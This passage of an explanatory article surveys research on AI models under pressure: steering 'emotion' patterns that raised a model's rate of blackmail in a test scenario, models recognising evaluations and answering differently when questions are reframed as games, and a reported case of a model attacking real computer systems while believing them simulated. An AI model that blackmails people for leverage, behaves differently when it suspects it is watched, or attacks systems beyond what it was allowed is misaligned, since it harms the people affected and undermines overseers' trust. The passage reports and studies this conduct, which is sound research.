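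Weakening the "nervous" pattern increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts. Slightly strengthening the "angry" pattern also increased blackmail, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair instead and lost its leverage. This rise and fall in blackmail looks like the upside-down U from research on human stress, though it reflects how often the model made threats, not how well it performed.

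The study does not show that the model feels anything, nor do Sofroniew and colleagues claim that it does. They found no lasting emotional state. The patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant at each point in the text, which may be the user's or that of a character in a story. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to their term "functional emotions", because sorting situations into categories and influencing responses is only part of what emotions do in living things.

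The experiments artificially strengthened and weakened the patterns, so they do not show how much an ordinary deadline changes them. They also do not show whether a "desperate" model notices less or loses track of information, as stressed people do.

### When a crisis looks like a test

All of these scenarios are text, and a model may treat them as exercises. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Several of Touchent's models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike, but answered when he called it a board game.

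A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because it expects someone to grade it, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In the 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems while reasoning that they were simulated. Experiments on people have the same problem, because the volunteers know they are in an experiment.

The results also go out of date quickly. Payne's games, published in February 2026, used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had already replaced with Sonnet 4.5. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues reported on Sonnet 4.5 and Touchent reported on Sonnet 4.6. Jensen and colleagues say their findings apply only to the exact versions they tested, and that anyone who adds documents, tools or standing instructions to a model should test the combination separately.
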